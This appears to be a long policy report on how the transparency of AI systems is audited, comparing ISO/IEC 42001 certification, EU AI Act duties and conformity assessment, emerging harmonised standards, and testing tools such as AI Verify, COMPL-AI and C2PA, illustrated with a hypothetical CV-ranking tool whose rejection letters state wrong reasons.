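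An auditor may ask the developer to rescore the would-be supervisor's application without the employment gap, but the rules don't require it. What the auditors check depends largely on another control, which requires the developer to define how it verifies its system and by what criteria. If those criteria include whether the letters are correct, the auditors will look for the test results. If they cover only speed and crashes, the auditors may confirm only that the developer ran those tests.

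### Who may audit, and for how long

ISO/IEC 42006 was published on 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025). Its rules, as reproduced by NABCB, require an auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and understand methods such as machine learning. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back to the responsible part of the management system. A team with these skills should be able to question the sentence about the letters.

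The experience requirement for team leaders is temporarily looser. They normally need experience from audits under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, however, three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, can replace the AI audits. This exception is understandable because few auditors have experience with a new standard, but an auditor whose background is in information security may not think to question an AI system's explanations.

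Audit time depends on an organization's role in AI and how many of its people work on it. According to *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, a maker with 30 people working on AI would need about 8.5 auditor days as an AI producer and 11.5 if it had several roles. If the auditors spent all this time on the 38 controls and divided it evenly, the six controls on information would get between one and two days. In practice, those six would get less because the auditors must also cover leadership, risk assessment, internal audits and the rest of the standard.

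To protect its impartiality, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audits. These rules don't remove the ordinary commercial tie between auditors and the companies they certify, since those companies are their clients.

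Accreditation bodies, such as NABCB in India or the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, assess the certifiers. Accreditation gives a buyer a reason to trust the certifier and somewhere to complain. In one part of the process, the certification body fills in NABCB's checklist by stating where its own documents address each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark the answers. An accreditor can thus assess the certifier, and the certifier can assess the maker, without anyone checking the tool by rescoring an application.

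Certifiers may also have to work without some of the client's confidential material, such as source code or raw data. Before the audit, they ask whether the client needs to withhold any, and decide whether they can audit the management system adequately without it. If they can't, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. A certifier could reasonably decide that it doesn't need the source code to audit a management system, but someone testing the letters might need it.

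### Certificates at AI companies

The certificates that AI developers hold differ considerably in scope. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate on 18 December 2024, and Google now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its AI management system on 13 January 2025, issued by Schellman, a certification body accredited by ANAB. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broad scope that covers the company's consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as producer and provider.

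Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as covered by its certificate. The certification body Mastermind issued that certificate (Microsoft, March 2025), and a second one covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)* (Menhinick and Faini, March 2026) gives the scope of Oracle's certificate as the company's portfolio of AI services.

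The first Google, Anthropic and Copilot certificates predate the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, so their certifiers could not yet follow its final rules on competence and audit time. An employer that builds its own hiring assistant on Copilot also can't rely on Microsoft's certificate alone. Microsoft tells customers that they may use the certificate in their own assessment but must engage an assessor for their own controls and implementation.

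IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that the certification process took less than three months and found no nonconformities. They state the scope correctly, but also write that the certification "validates that IBM Granite aligns with internationally recognized best practices" and quote an IBM vice-president who calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar". A hurried buyer could easily conclude from these statements that the auditors had tested the models.

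The certification rules are meant to prevent this misunderstanding. Certified companies may not use their certification to imply that the certifier has approved a product, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The maker of the ranking tool could write "our AI management system is certified" on its website, with the scope and the certifier's name, but could not label the tool "certified fair and transparent".

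European standards bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which iTeh's catalogue entry *Information technology* (2026) lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The same bodies have drafted a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the Act.

### Does certification change conduct?

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for good studies of its effects, but older related standards have a longer record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not adopt the standard. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total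 injury costs did not.

Iñaki Heras, Gavin Dick and Martí Casadesús (2002) found a less favorable result when they compared 400 certified Spanish companies with 400 uncertified ones in *ISO 9000 Registration's Impact on Sales and Profitability*. The certified companies were more profitable, but they already had been before certification. It seems that more profitable companies were more likely to seek certification. Levine and Toffel's matching reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because companies chose whether to adopt ISO 9001.

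The evidence on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is similarly divided. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after accounting for past emissions and compliance. *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001* (Olivier Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour meant to display conformity. These findings are compatible, because a management system can be partly for show and still lead an organisation to reduce its emissions.

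Certification may not bring the same benefit for transparency. The pollution study could use emissions figures that facilities had to report by law. No comparable figures exist for how many rejection letters give the wrong reason, so companies and researchers would not easily notice if certification had no effect on the accuracy of those reasons.

A company with a certified quality system can still sell a product that fails quality standards, as the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system under European medical device law. In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier had visited PIP eight times between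 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but had never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to inspect devices, examine business records or visit unannounced, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved silicone from the auditors. One fraudulent company doesn't show that certified companies are generally dishonest. The case is more useful for AI as a lesson about where auditors can find evidence. PIP had to buy its silicone, so auditors might have discovered it by searching the purchasing records. The maker of the ranking tool has made an honest mistake, and auditors won't learn from its invoices that its letters give the wrong reasons.

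### What the controls make possible

Defenders of management standards can answer much of this criticism well, because controls on event logs, technical documentation and responsibilities can preserve the evidence an auditor needs and identify whom to contact. To test the would-be supervisor's letter, an auditor needs her application as the tool received it, the version of the model that scored it, and someone with the authority and skill to run it again. If the maker has kept no logs, overwritten the old model and never decided who is responsible for the letters, no product test can establish what happened.

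They also suit frequently updated models better than a single product test does. A certified company must plan changes to its management system and repeat its risk and impact assessments when it proposes significant changes. It can add a new test of the letters to that routine.

The company still partly decides how much evidence is kept. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires logging while the system is in use but doesn't specify what the log must contain. Under the guidance, a log "can" include the time of use, the data the system processed, and outputs outside the intended range. These examples don't include the model version or the reasons for a score, so an auditor may find a complete set of logs that doesn't help reconstruct a rejection.

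A buyer can ask the maker to close this gap within the standard. The maker would record the model version in its log, add a rescoring test of the letters to its verification criteria, and run that test before each release. At the next surveillance audit, the certification body could ask for the results and for proof that someone had acted on any failures. The certificate would then be based partly on a test of the tool, although the maker would have designed and run that test.

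## What does the EU AI Act require to be documented, and who checks it?

The EU AI Act will leave the maker of the ranking tool less choice than ISO/IEC 42001, which largely lets a certified company decide what its logs contain and whether it tests its rejection letters. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. The maker of a high-risk system must keep a technical file on it, build in logging and give the employer instructions. For hiring tools, these duties start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in full on EUR-Lex, postponed them less than a week before that date.

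The Act also requires notices to the public and documentation of general-purpose AI models. Each set of duties includes items that an auditor can look up and terms that she has to interpret.

| Audience | What the Act requires | An auditor can look up | An auditor must judge | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | The version number; signed and dated test reports | Whether a description is "detailed" | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
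| Anyone who later traces what the system did | Logs (Article 12) | Whether the system records events automatically | Which events are "relevant" | The same date |
| Deployers | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Contact details; a stated level of accuracy | Whether the system is "sufficiently transparent" | The same date |
| The public | Notices and marks (Article 50) | Whether a chatbot identifies itself as AI | Whether a mark is "robust" | 2 August 2026 |
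| The Commission, companies that build on a model, and the public | Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | The number of parameters | Whether a summary of the training content is "sufficiently detailed" | 2 August 2025 |

High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

### The technical file

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the maker to draw up technical documentation before selling the tool and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check. Article 11 does not give the employer or the applicants access to it.

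The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. A clerk could check some items, such as the software versions, the signed and dated test reports, and the copy of the declaration of conformity. Other items require an expert. For instance, the documentation must explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system, and an auditor can confirm that this explanation exists without finding it convincing.

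Two of the items could show that the rejection letters are false. The maker must describe the tool's architecture and explain how its components feed into each other. An accurate description would show that the letters' reasons don't come from the component that computes the score, and a careful reader would then see that the guide for recruiters is wrong.

Annex IV also requires the maker to document the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other relevant requirements for high-risk systems, which include transparency. An authority could therefore ask how the maker measured the tool's transparency, and the maker should have an answer on file. But the annex doesn't prescribe a metric or a passing score, so the maker could report how often an applicant's score rises when someone corrects the stated reasons, or just how many recruiters opened the guide.

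Small and medium-sized companies may provide all this on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended the option to somewhat larger firms. A maker of hiring software could well qualify, so the form's design will determine how much an authority learns about the tool's architecture.

### Logs

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. An auditor can check this by submitting an application and looking for the entry. Deciding whether the entry contains enough information is harder. The log must make the system as traceable as its intended purpose requires, and it must record events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring after sale, and for the employer's own monitoring. The article sets minimum contents only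 for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

Article 12 therefore has the same gap as ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could argue that a log without the model version fails the article because it can't help anyone identify a substantial modification. That is a good argument, but the maker could dispute it much more easily than if the article listed the model version as a required field. The retention rule is clearer, since Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the employer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

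### Instructions for the employer

Auditors will probably argue most about the phrase "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13. A high-risk system must meet this standard so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* adds that the type and degree of transparency should help the maker and the deployer meet their other obligations, but it sets no threshold for what is sufficient. For example, it doesn't specify whether a recruiter who sees a score of 61 needs to know how much the score might change if the tool ran again, or only that a higher score is better.

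The list of items for the instructions for use is easier to work with. The maker must state its contact details, the tool's intended purpose, the level of accuracy it tested and the metric it used, the measures for human oversight, and the expected lifetime and maintenance. But some items are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". These include the tool's performance for particular groups of people, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output, and the information that recruiters need to interpret one. A maker that leaves them out will presumably say they did not apply, and the auditor then has to show that they did.

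Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The word "correct" makes truth an explicit requirement, which it is not in the ISO/IEC definitions of transparency or the controls of ISO/IEC 42001. The false sentence in the guide for recruiters could pass a certification audit but would breach Article 13.

If the maker describes the letters in its instructions, Article 13 requires the description to be correct, so an auditor can check the instructions by testing the letters. Article 13 doesn't require the letters themselves to match the computation, so a cautious maker might remove the description to avoid the test.

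The rejected applicant never receives these instructions. Article 26 requires the employer to tell her that it used a high-risk system on her application. She also has a separate right to an explanation from the employer, not the maker.

### Notices and marks for the public

The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. They must also ensure that the outputs of generative systems carry marks that software can read, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. Deployers have duties too, such as labelling deepfakes.

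The amending regulation allowed one grace period, which has just expired. Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

An auditor can check for a notice by opening the questionnaire as an applicant would. The Act requires marks on AI-generated content to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but it sets no threshold for any of these, so whether the marks pass depends on the technical test the auditor chooses.

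Article 50 may cover the ranking tool, depending on its design. If a chatbot asks applicants the questions, it needs a notice. If a language model writes the letters, they probably need a mark showing that software wrote them. The mark would not explain why the applicant scored badly.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

If the maker uses another company's language model to write the letters, that company has its own duties under Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many tasks. It must keep the file described in Annex XI for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. It must also give companies that build on the model a smaller set of information, described in Annex XII, and publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. Companies whose models were on the market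 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11* page shows a further mixture of hard and soft requirements. The required documentation starts with the tasks the model is intended to perform, but the whole list applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". An auditor can check a stated number of parameters against the developer's records, but she can't look up how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content must be.

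The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its documentation form combines the items from both annexes and indicates who should receive each one, so an auditor can at least spot an empty field. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but according to the recitals of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

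The Annex XII information may not be enough for the maker of the ranking tool to test its letters. Article 25 therefore requires the maker and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Under the amendment, breaches of this duty can lead to fines.

### How the maker assesses its own tool

A high-risk system must be shown to meet the requirements before it goes on sale, and for hiring tools the maker does this itself. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, the fourth of which is employment. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for all of them except biometrics, so no notified body takes part in assessing a hiring tool, even where no harmonised standard exists.

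artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out the procedure in three short steps:

1. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and its monitoring of the tool after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

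The maker then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, the sign that a product complies with EU law.

Annex VI does not require the maker to run the tool. The main evidence of how the tool behaves is the test reports, and the maker chose what to test. If nobody tested the letters, the employee in charge could complete all three steps without discovering that the reasons in them are false. A conscientious employee might notice that the file contains no metric for transparency, but she would be raising the problem with her own employer shortly before a launch.

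Self-assessment isn't unusual or necessarily lax. EU law also lets kettle makers declare conformity themselves. But there is no published limit for "sufficiently transparent" that outsiders could test an AI system against, as they can with a kettle, and the file that might justify the maker's claim is not public.

The maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The maker could state in its file that the tool learns from each month's hiring decisions, and so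 avoid a new assessment every month. It would also have to describe how it keeps the tool compliant as the tool changes, and an auditor should check that description for a recurring test of the letters.

The Commission can move hiring tools to the notified-body procedure without a new law. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

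### What a notified body may demand

Providers of biometric systems must get an outside assessment before sale if they have not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), or if none exist. Providers that have fully applied them may choose between an outside assessment by a notified body and internal control. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the amendment adds an assessment of the quality management system.

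The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* describes the full procedure. The provider applies to one notified body and declares that it has not applied to another, which prevents it from seeking a more lenient one at the same time. The notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It issues a certificate if the AI system conforms; otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the problem is in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again, and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

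The notified body can always read the documentation, and it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It may also demand further evidence or tests from the provider, and it must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, when this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

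These powers would be enough to catch the false letters. A tester needs a working copy of the tool, but not its parameters, to rescore an application with the employment gap closed. A notified body could therefore arguably do this as one of its own tests without meeting the conditions for access to the model. It would have to devise the test itself, though, because Annex VII doesn't prescribe any.

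Under the present rules, a notified body will not assess the ranking tool. The amending regulation introduced a list of codes for the kinds of system that notified bodies can assess, and among the uses in Annex III, the codes cover only biometric systems.

### What authorities can do after the sale

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can examine the ranking tool later. Article 74, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to give these authorities full access to the documentation and the data used in development, where relevant and necessary for their task. Access to source code has stricter conditions. Under the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, another law firm, the authority must need the code to assess conformity, and must have either exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents or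 found them insufficient.

The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets an authority acquire a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it. This power may be more useful for checking the letters. The authority could pose as an employer, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the employment gap, and compare the scores and letters. If it establishes a breach, it can order corrections and, if necessary, have the tool taken off the market.

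The rejected applicant can start this process, because Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. An equality body can also help, since the amended Article 77 allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation through that authority when they need it for their work.

If the maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside the tool, the AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises the maker. The amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, appoint independent experts, and order a company to provide access to its system and explain it. If a company refuses, the Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. The national authority still supervises the employer unless the employer belongs to the same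 group.

These powers are much stronger than a certification body's under ISO/IEC 42001, but they are used less regularly. A certified company expects auditors every year, but the maker of a hiring tool might never hear from an authority unless somebody complains. The applicant has little reason to complain about a plausible letter, because she would first have to suspect that its reasons were false, and she can't rescore her own application to check.

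### The standards that exist in December 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's vague terms more precise. According to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, following them gives a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A company that follows a logging standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity with Article 13.

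| Document | Subject | State in early December 2026 | What it could help an auditor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited in the Official Journal | The maker's procedures |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | Which events and details a log must contain |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In preparation, apparently not yet out for public comment | What deployers must receive, and in what form |
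| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comment period ended in October 2026 | Whether a recruiter can understand and overrule a score |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls EN 18286 the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It appears to be the only standard cited for the Act so far.

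Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that EN 18286 is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) lists Article 17 duties that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover, such as having a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. BSI sells certification and has an interest in new standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 does leave these gaps, because it was not written for the Act. For the rejection letters, EN 18286 helps with the first step of the maker's self-assessment. It can make the testing procedures easier to audit, but it does not set a pass mark for an explanation.

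The three drafts in the 18229 series are more directly relevant. The logging draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 given in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. DIN, the German standards body, collected comments on the human oversight draft until 7 October 2026. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page lists the draft from 105.20 euros.

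The transparency draft is harder to trace, and catalogues number it differently. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as Part 2 of prEN 18229. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026) still listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3, while an entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the number 18229-2 to accuracy and robustness. An auditor told "we follow prEN 18229-2" would therefore need to ask for the title to know which draft is meant.

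According to StandICT.eu, the transparency draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. It should therefore include "shall" statements that an auditor can test, perhaps on what instructions for use must contain. It is unlikely to specify how many reasons a job rejection letter needs, or how often those reasons must be correct. A sector standard would be needed for that, and none seems to be in preparation for recruitment.

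VDE expects another planned standard, prEN 18285, to set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement of the Act. It should mainly help notified bodies, but a maker that assesses its own tool could also use the list of evidence.

EN 18286 went to enquiry in October 2025 and reached the Official Journal about a year later. If the transparency draft takes as long, its enquiry must open almost immediately for the standard to be ready by December 2027. If it isn't ready, Annex IV requires the maker to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. An auditor would then have to assess each maker's own idea of sufficient transparency.

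Some critics object to giving standards bodies this much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman that the drafting lacked transparency and inclusiveness. The European Commission acknowledged the complaint in its reply to the inquiry.

### The case for and against the delay

The late standards were also the main argument for postponing the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to these delays and to the late creation of national authorities. The lawmakers concluded that the resulting costs were too high to justify keeping the original date. They have a point, because without standards, makers would have had to guess what "sufficiently transparent" means, and some countries might have had no authority ready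 to tell them whether their interpretation was correct.

In a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core rules for high-risk systems. They had good reason, because a maker doesn't need a standard to state its tool's intended purpose, sign its test reports or correct a false sentence in its instructions. The delay covers these duties along with the vague ones, so for sixteen more months hiring tools can go on sale in the EU without meeting them.

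The delay may last much longer for tools already on sale. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, a system reaches the market when the first unit of that type and model goes on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but the employer in the example is a private company.

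The ranking tool could therefore stay outside the rules as long as its maker doesn't change the design. The maker will probably want to update the scoring model at some point, and an authority would then have to decide whether the change was significant. The authority would need to compare the old and new versions, but the Act doesn't require the maker to keep a record of either until the rules apply.

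## Which ready-made tests exist, and how reliable are they?

An auditor who has to interpret "sufficiently transparent" can save some work by looking for an existing test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into activities an assessor can carry out. It divides these activities into controls, such as checks of documents and procedures, and tests, which examine how a system behaves.

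Six of the eight transparency activities are controls, in which the assessor checks for standard documentation of the model and of the datasets, a notice that users are dealing with AI, a statement of limitations, a warning about known risks, and plain-language explanations of technical terms.

That leaves two tests. In one, the assessor checks that the system uses a recognised technique to explain its outputs in a way people can understand. The technique might be feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs, or a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. For the ranking tool, the result could be a list showing that ten years' experience added 12 points and a missing certificate took away 5. If the tool passes, the assessor knows it can produce such a list, but needs a separate measurement of fidelity to find out whether the numbers are right.

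The other test concerns saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output. They are mostly known from image recognition, but software could also highlight words in a CV. The assessor checks whether the map highlights "relevant" regions, and the result depends on how she defines the word. A recruiter would probably consider a missing first-aid certificate relevant for a shift supervisor. If the assessor goes by the recruiter's opinion, a map that highlights the certificates section will pass even when the two-year employment gap caused the low score.

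Buscemi and his co-authors give no thresholds for either test, and they don't present their list as prescriptive or exhaustive. The two ISO/IEC documents on transparency and explainability don't set a pass mark either. The transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, is modular, so the maker of the ranking tool could document its own product and refer to a supplier's documentation for the language model inside. An auditor can turn the taxonomy into a checklist but has to decide which items matter. The technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, offers terms and methods for explaining outputs.

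### Tools that an auditor can run

Several organisations have gone further and built something that an auditor or a company can actually use.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify checklist | Company documents | "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each item, with comments | No overall pass mark |
| AI Verify technical tests | A model file, datasets and test settings | A report with figures | None for explanations |
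| COMPL-AI | A language model | Scores from 0 to 1 | None |
| C2PA conformance programme | Evidence about a product and its security | An entry on a public list | The product meets the published requirements |

Two public authorities in Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers eleven principles and has included generative AI since May 2025. It has 15 checks for transparency and one for explainability.

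Each checklist item names a desired outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence needed to show the process took place. One item requires the company to tell people affected by a decision which factors led to it. AI Verify Foundation's example is "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The maker of the ranking tool could answer "Yes" and file the would-be supervisor's rejection letter as evidence, without anyone having to check whether the missing certificate actually lowered her score.

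Some items are more demanding. One is to show that people know they are dealing with a machine, for which the framework suggests interviewing test subjects, giving them questionnaires or watching them use the system. Another is that logs should record whether a human accepted or rejected the system's recommendation, which would help an auditor check, for example, a claim that a recruiter reviewed an application.

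The toolkit also runs technical tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the user supplies the model as a file, and the toolkit tests it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. For explainability, the framework requires an analysis of how much each feature contributes to the results, but only for traditional, non-generative AI. The evidence is a record of these contributions, and no value would count as a failure. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) acknowledged that the toolkit did not define ethical standards and therefore had "no pass or fail".

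The values can still be useful, but an auditor would have to compare them with the rejection letters herself. If employment gaps strongly affected the scores but no letter mentioned a gap, she would have good reason to investigate the letters.

The repeatability check limits how much results can differ, but the system's owner sets that limit. An owner that allows a 20-point difference could score the same applicant 55 in the morning and 74 in the afternoon and still pass.

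COMPL-AI tests language models, so the maker of the ranking tool could use it on the model that writes the letters, if there is one, but not on the scoring. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, collected existing benchmarks, wrote some new ones and assigned each to a duty under the AI Act. They stress that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. Their transparency measure that is easiest to understand has 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some deliberately misleading, in which the model has to deny being human. The score is the share of correct answers. A model that claimed to be human four times would score about 0.95, and the auditor would have to decide whether four such claims are acceptable.

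To measure interpretability, Guldimann and his co-authors use calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual procedure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

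Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75 per cent. It gives another 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, which matches its stated confidence. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. This number can help a recruiter decide how far to trust the model's stated confidence, but it doesn't explain any particular answer. Buscemi and his co-authors also include calibration in their mapping, but under robustness and safety. The same measurement can therefore count as a transparency test in one suite and not in another.

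COMPL-AI tests compliance with the duty to mark generated text by measuring how reliably a detector recognises a model's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. It tests the detector on ordinary and paraphrased text, and counts how often the detector wrongly flags text without a watermark. All twelve models in the 2024 study scored 0 because none came with a built-in watermark. The suite has no measure of explainability. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tools for explaining what a language model writes, and no rigorous way to measure how successful an explanation is.

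COMPL-AI also combines its results into a transparency score, which an auditor should treat with caution. Providers have to inform others about their models' capabilities, so the score includes benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and coding. If a model gets better at writing code and nothing else changes, its transparency score goes up.

### Why labels are easier to test than explanations

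China's GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content that took effect on 1 September 2025, contains some of the most exact transparency rules. The text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side, or 50 pixels on an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. Two assessors who measure the same image should get the same result. A label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed. The standard also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored with a file about its origin and contents.

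Labels are also easier to test because the tester knows the right answer in advance. If she generates an image herself, she knows it needs a label. To test an explanation of a job applicant's score, she must first work out why the applicant got a 41. She must also consider who will read the explanation, which doesn't matter when she checks that a label is 50 pixels high.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has built a conformance programme for one kind of mark, its Content Credentials. These are digitally signed records that travel with a file and can state who made it, with which tool, and whether AI generated or edited it. The programme covers products that create these records, products that read them, and the authorities that issue the signing certificates.

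A company that applies must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a maker of software that creates the records must also describe the product's security, including how it generates and stores its keys. Products that create records must follow the specification and sign with a certificate on C2PA's trust list, while products that read them must produce correct validation results. C2PA publishes good and bad test files so developers can check that software that reads records accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones.

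The C2PA conformance programme opened in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed and others were queuing, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), which calls a pass "an independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly. Passes may have been less independent at first. Trust over IP's notes on a talk from the month before the launch, *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), reported that participants in the initial phase would declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. A buyer should therefore ask what the programme's staff checked for a particular product.

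A checker can report one of three results for a file. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the record or the content since the signature, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the file is valid and the signer is on the list. If the checker finds no record, the file may have come from a tool that doesn't attach one, or somebody may have removed it, perhaps by taking a screenshot. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a human made the content. C2PA recommends combining the record with a watermark and a digital fingerprint, since any one of the three can fail.

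Even a trusted record would not show the most important fact about the rejection letter, which is that the reason it gives is false. Content Credentials work with PDF files, so the maker could attach them to every letter. The applicant could then confirm that a language model wrote hers on 3 March and that nobody had altered it since.

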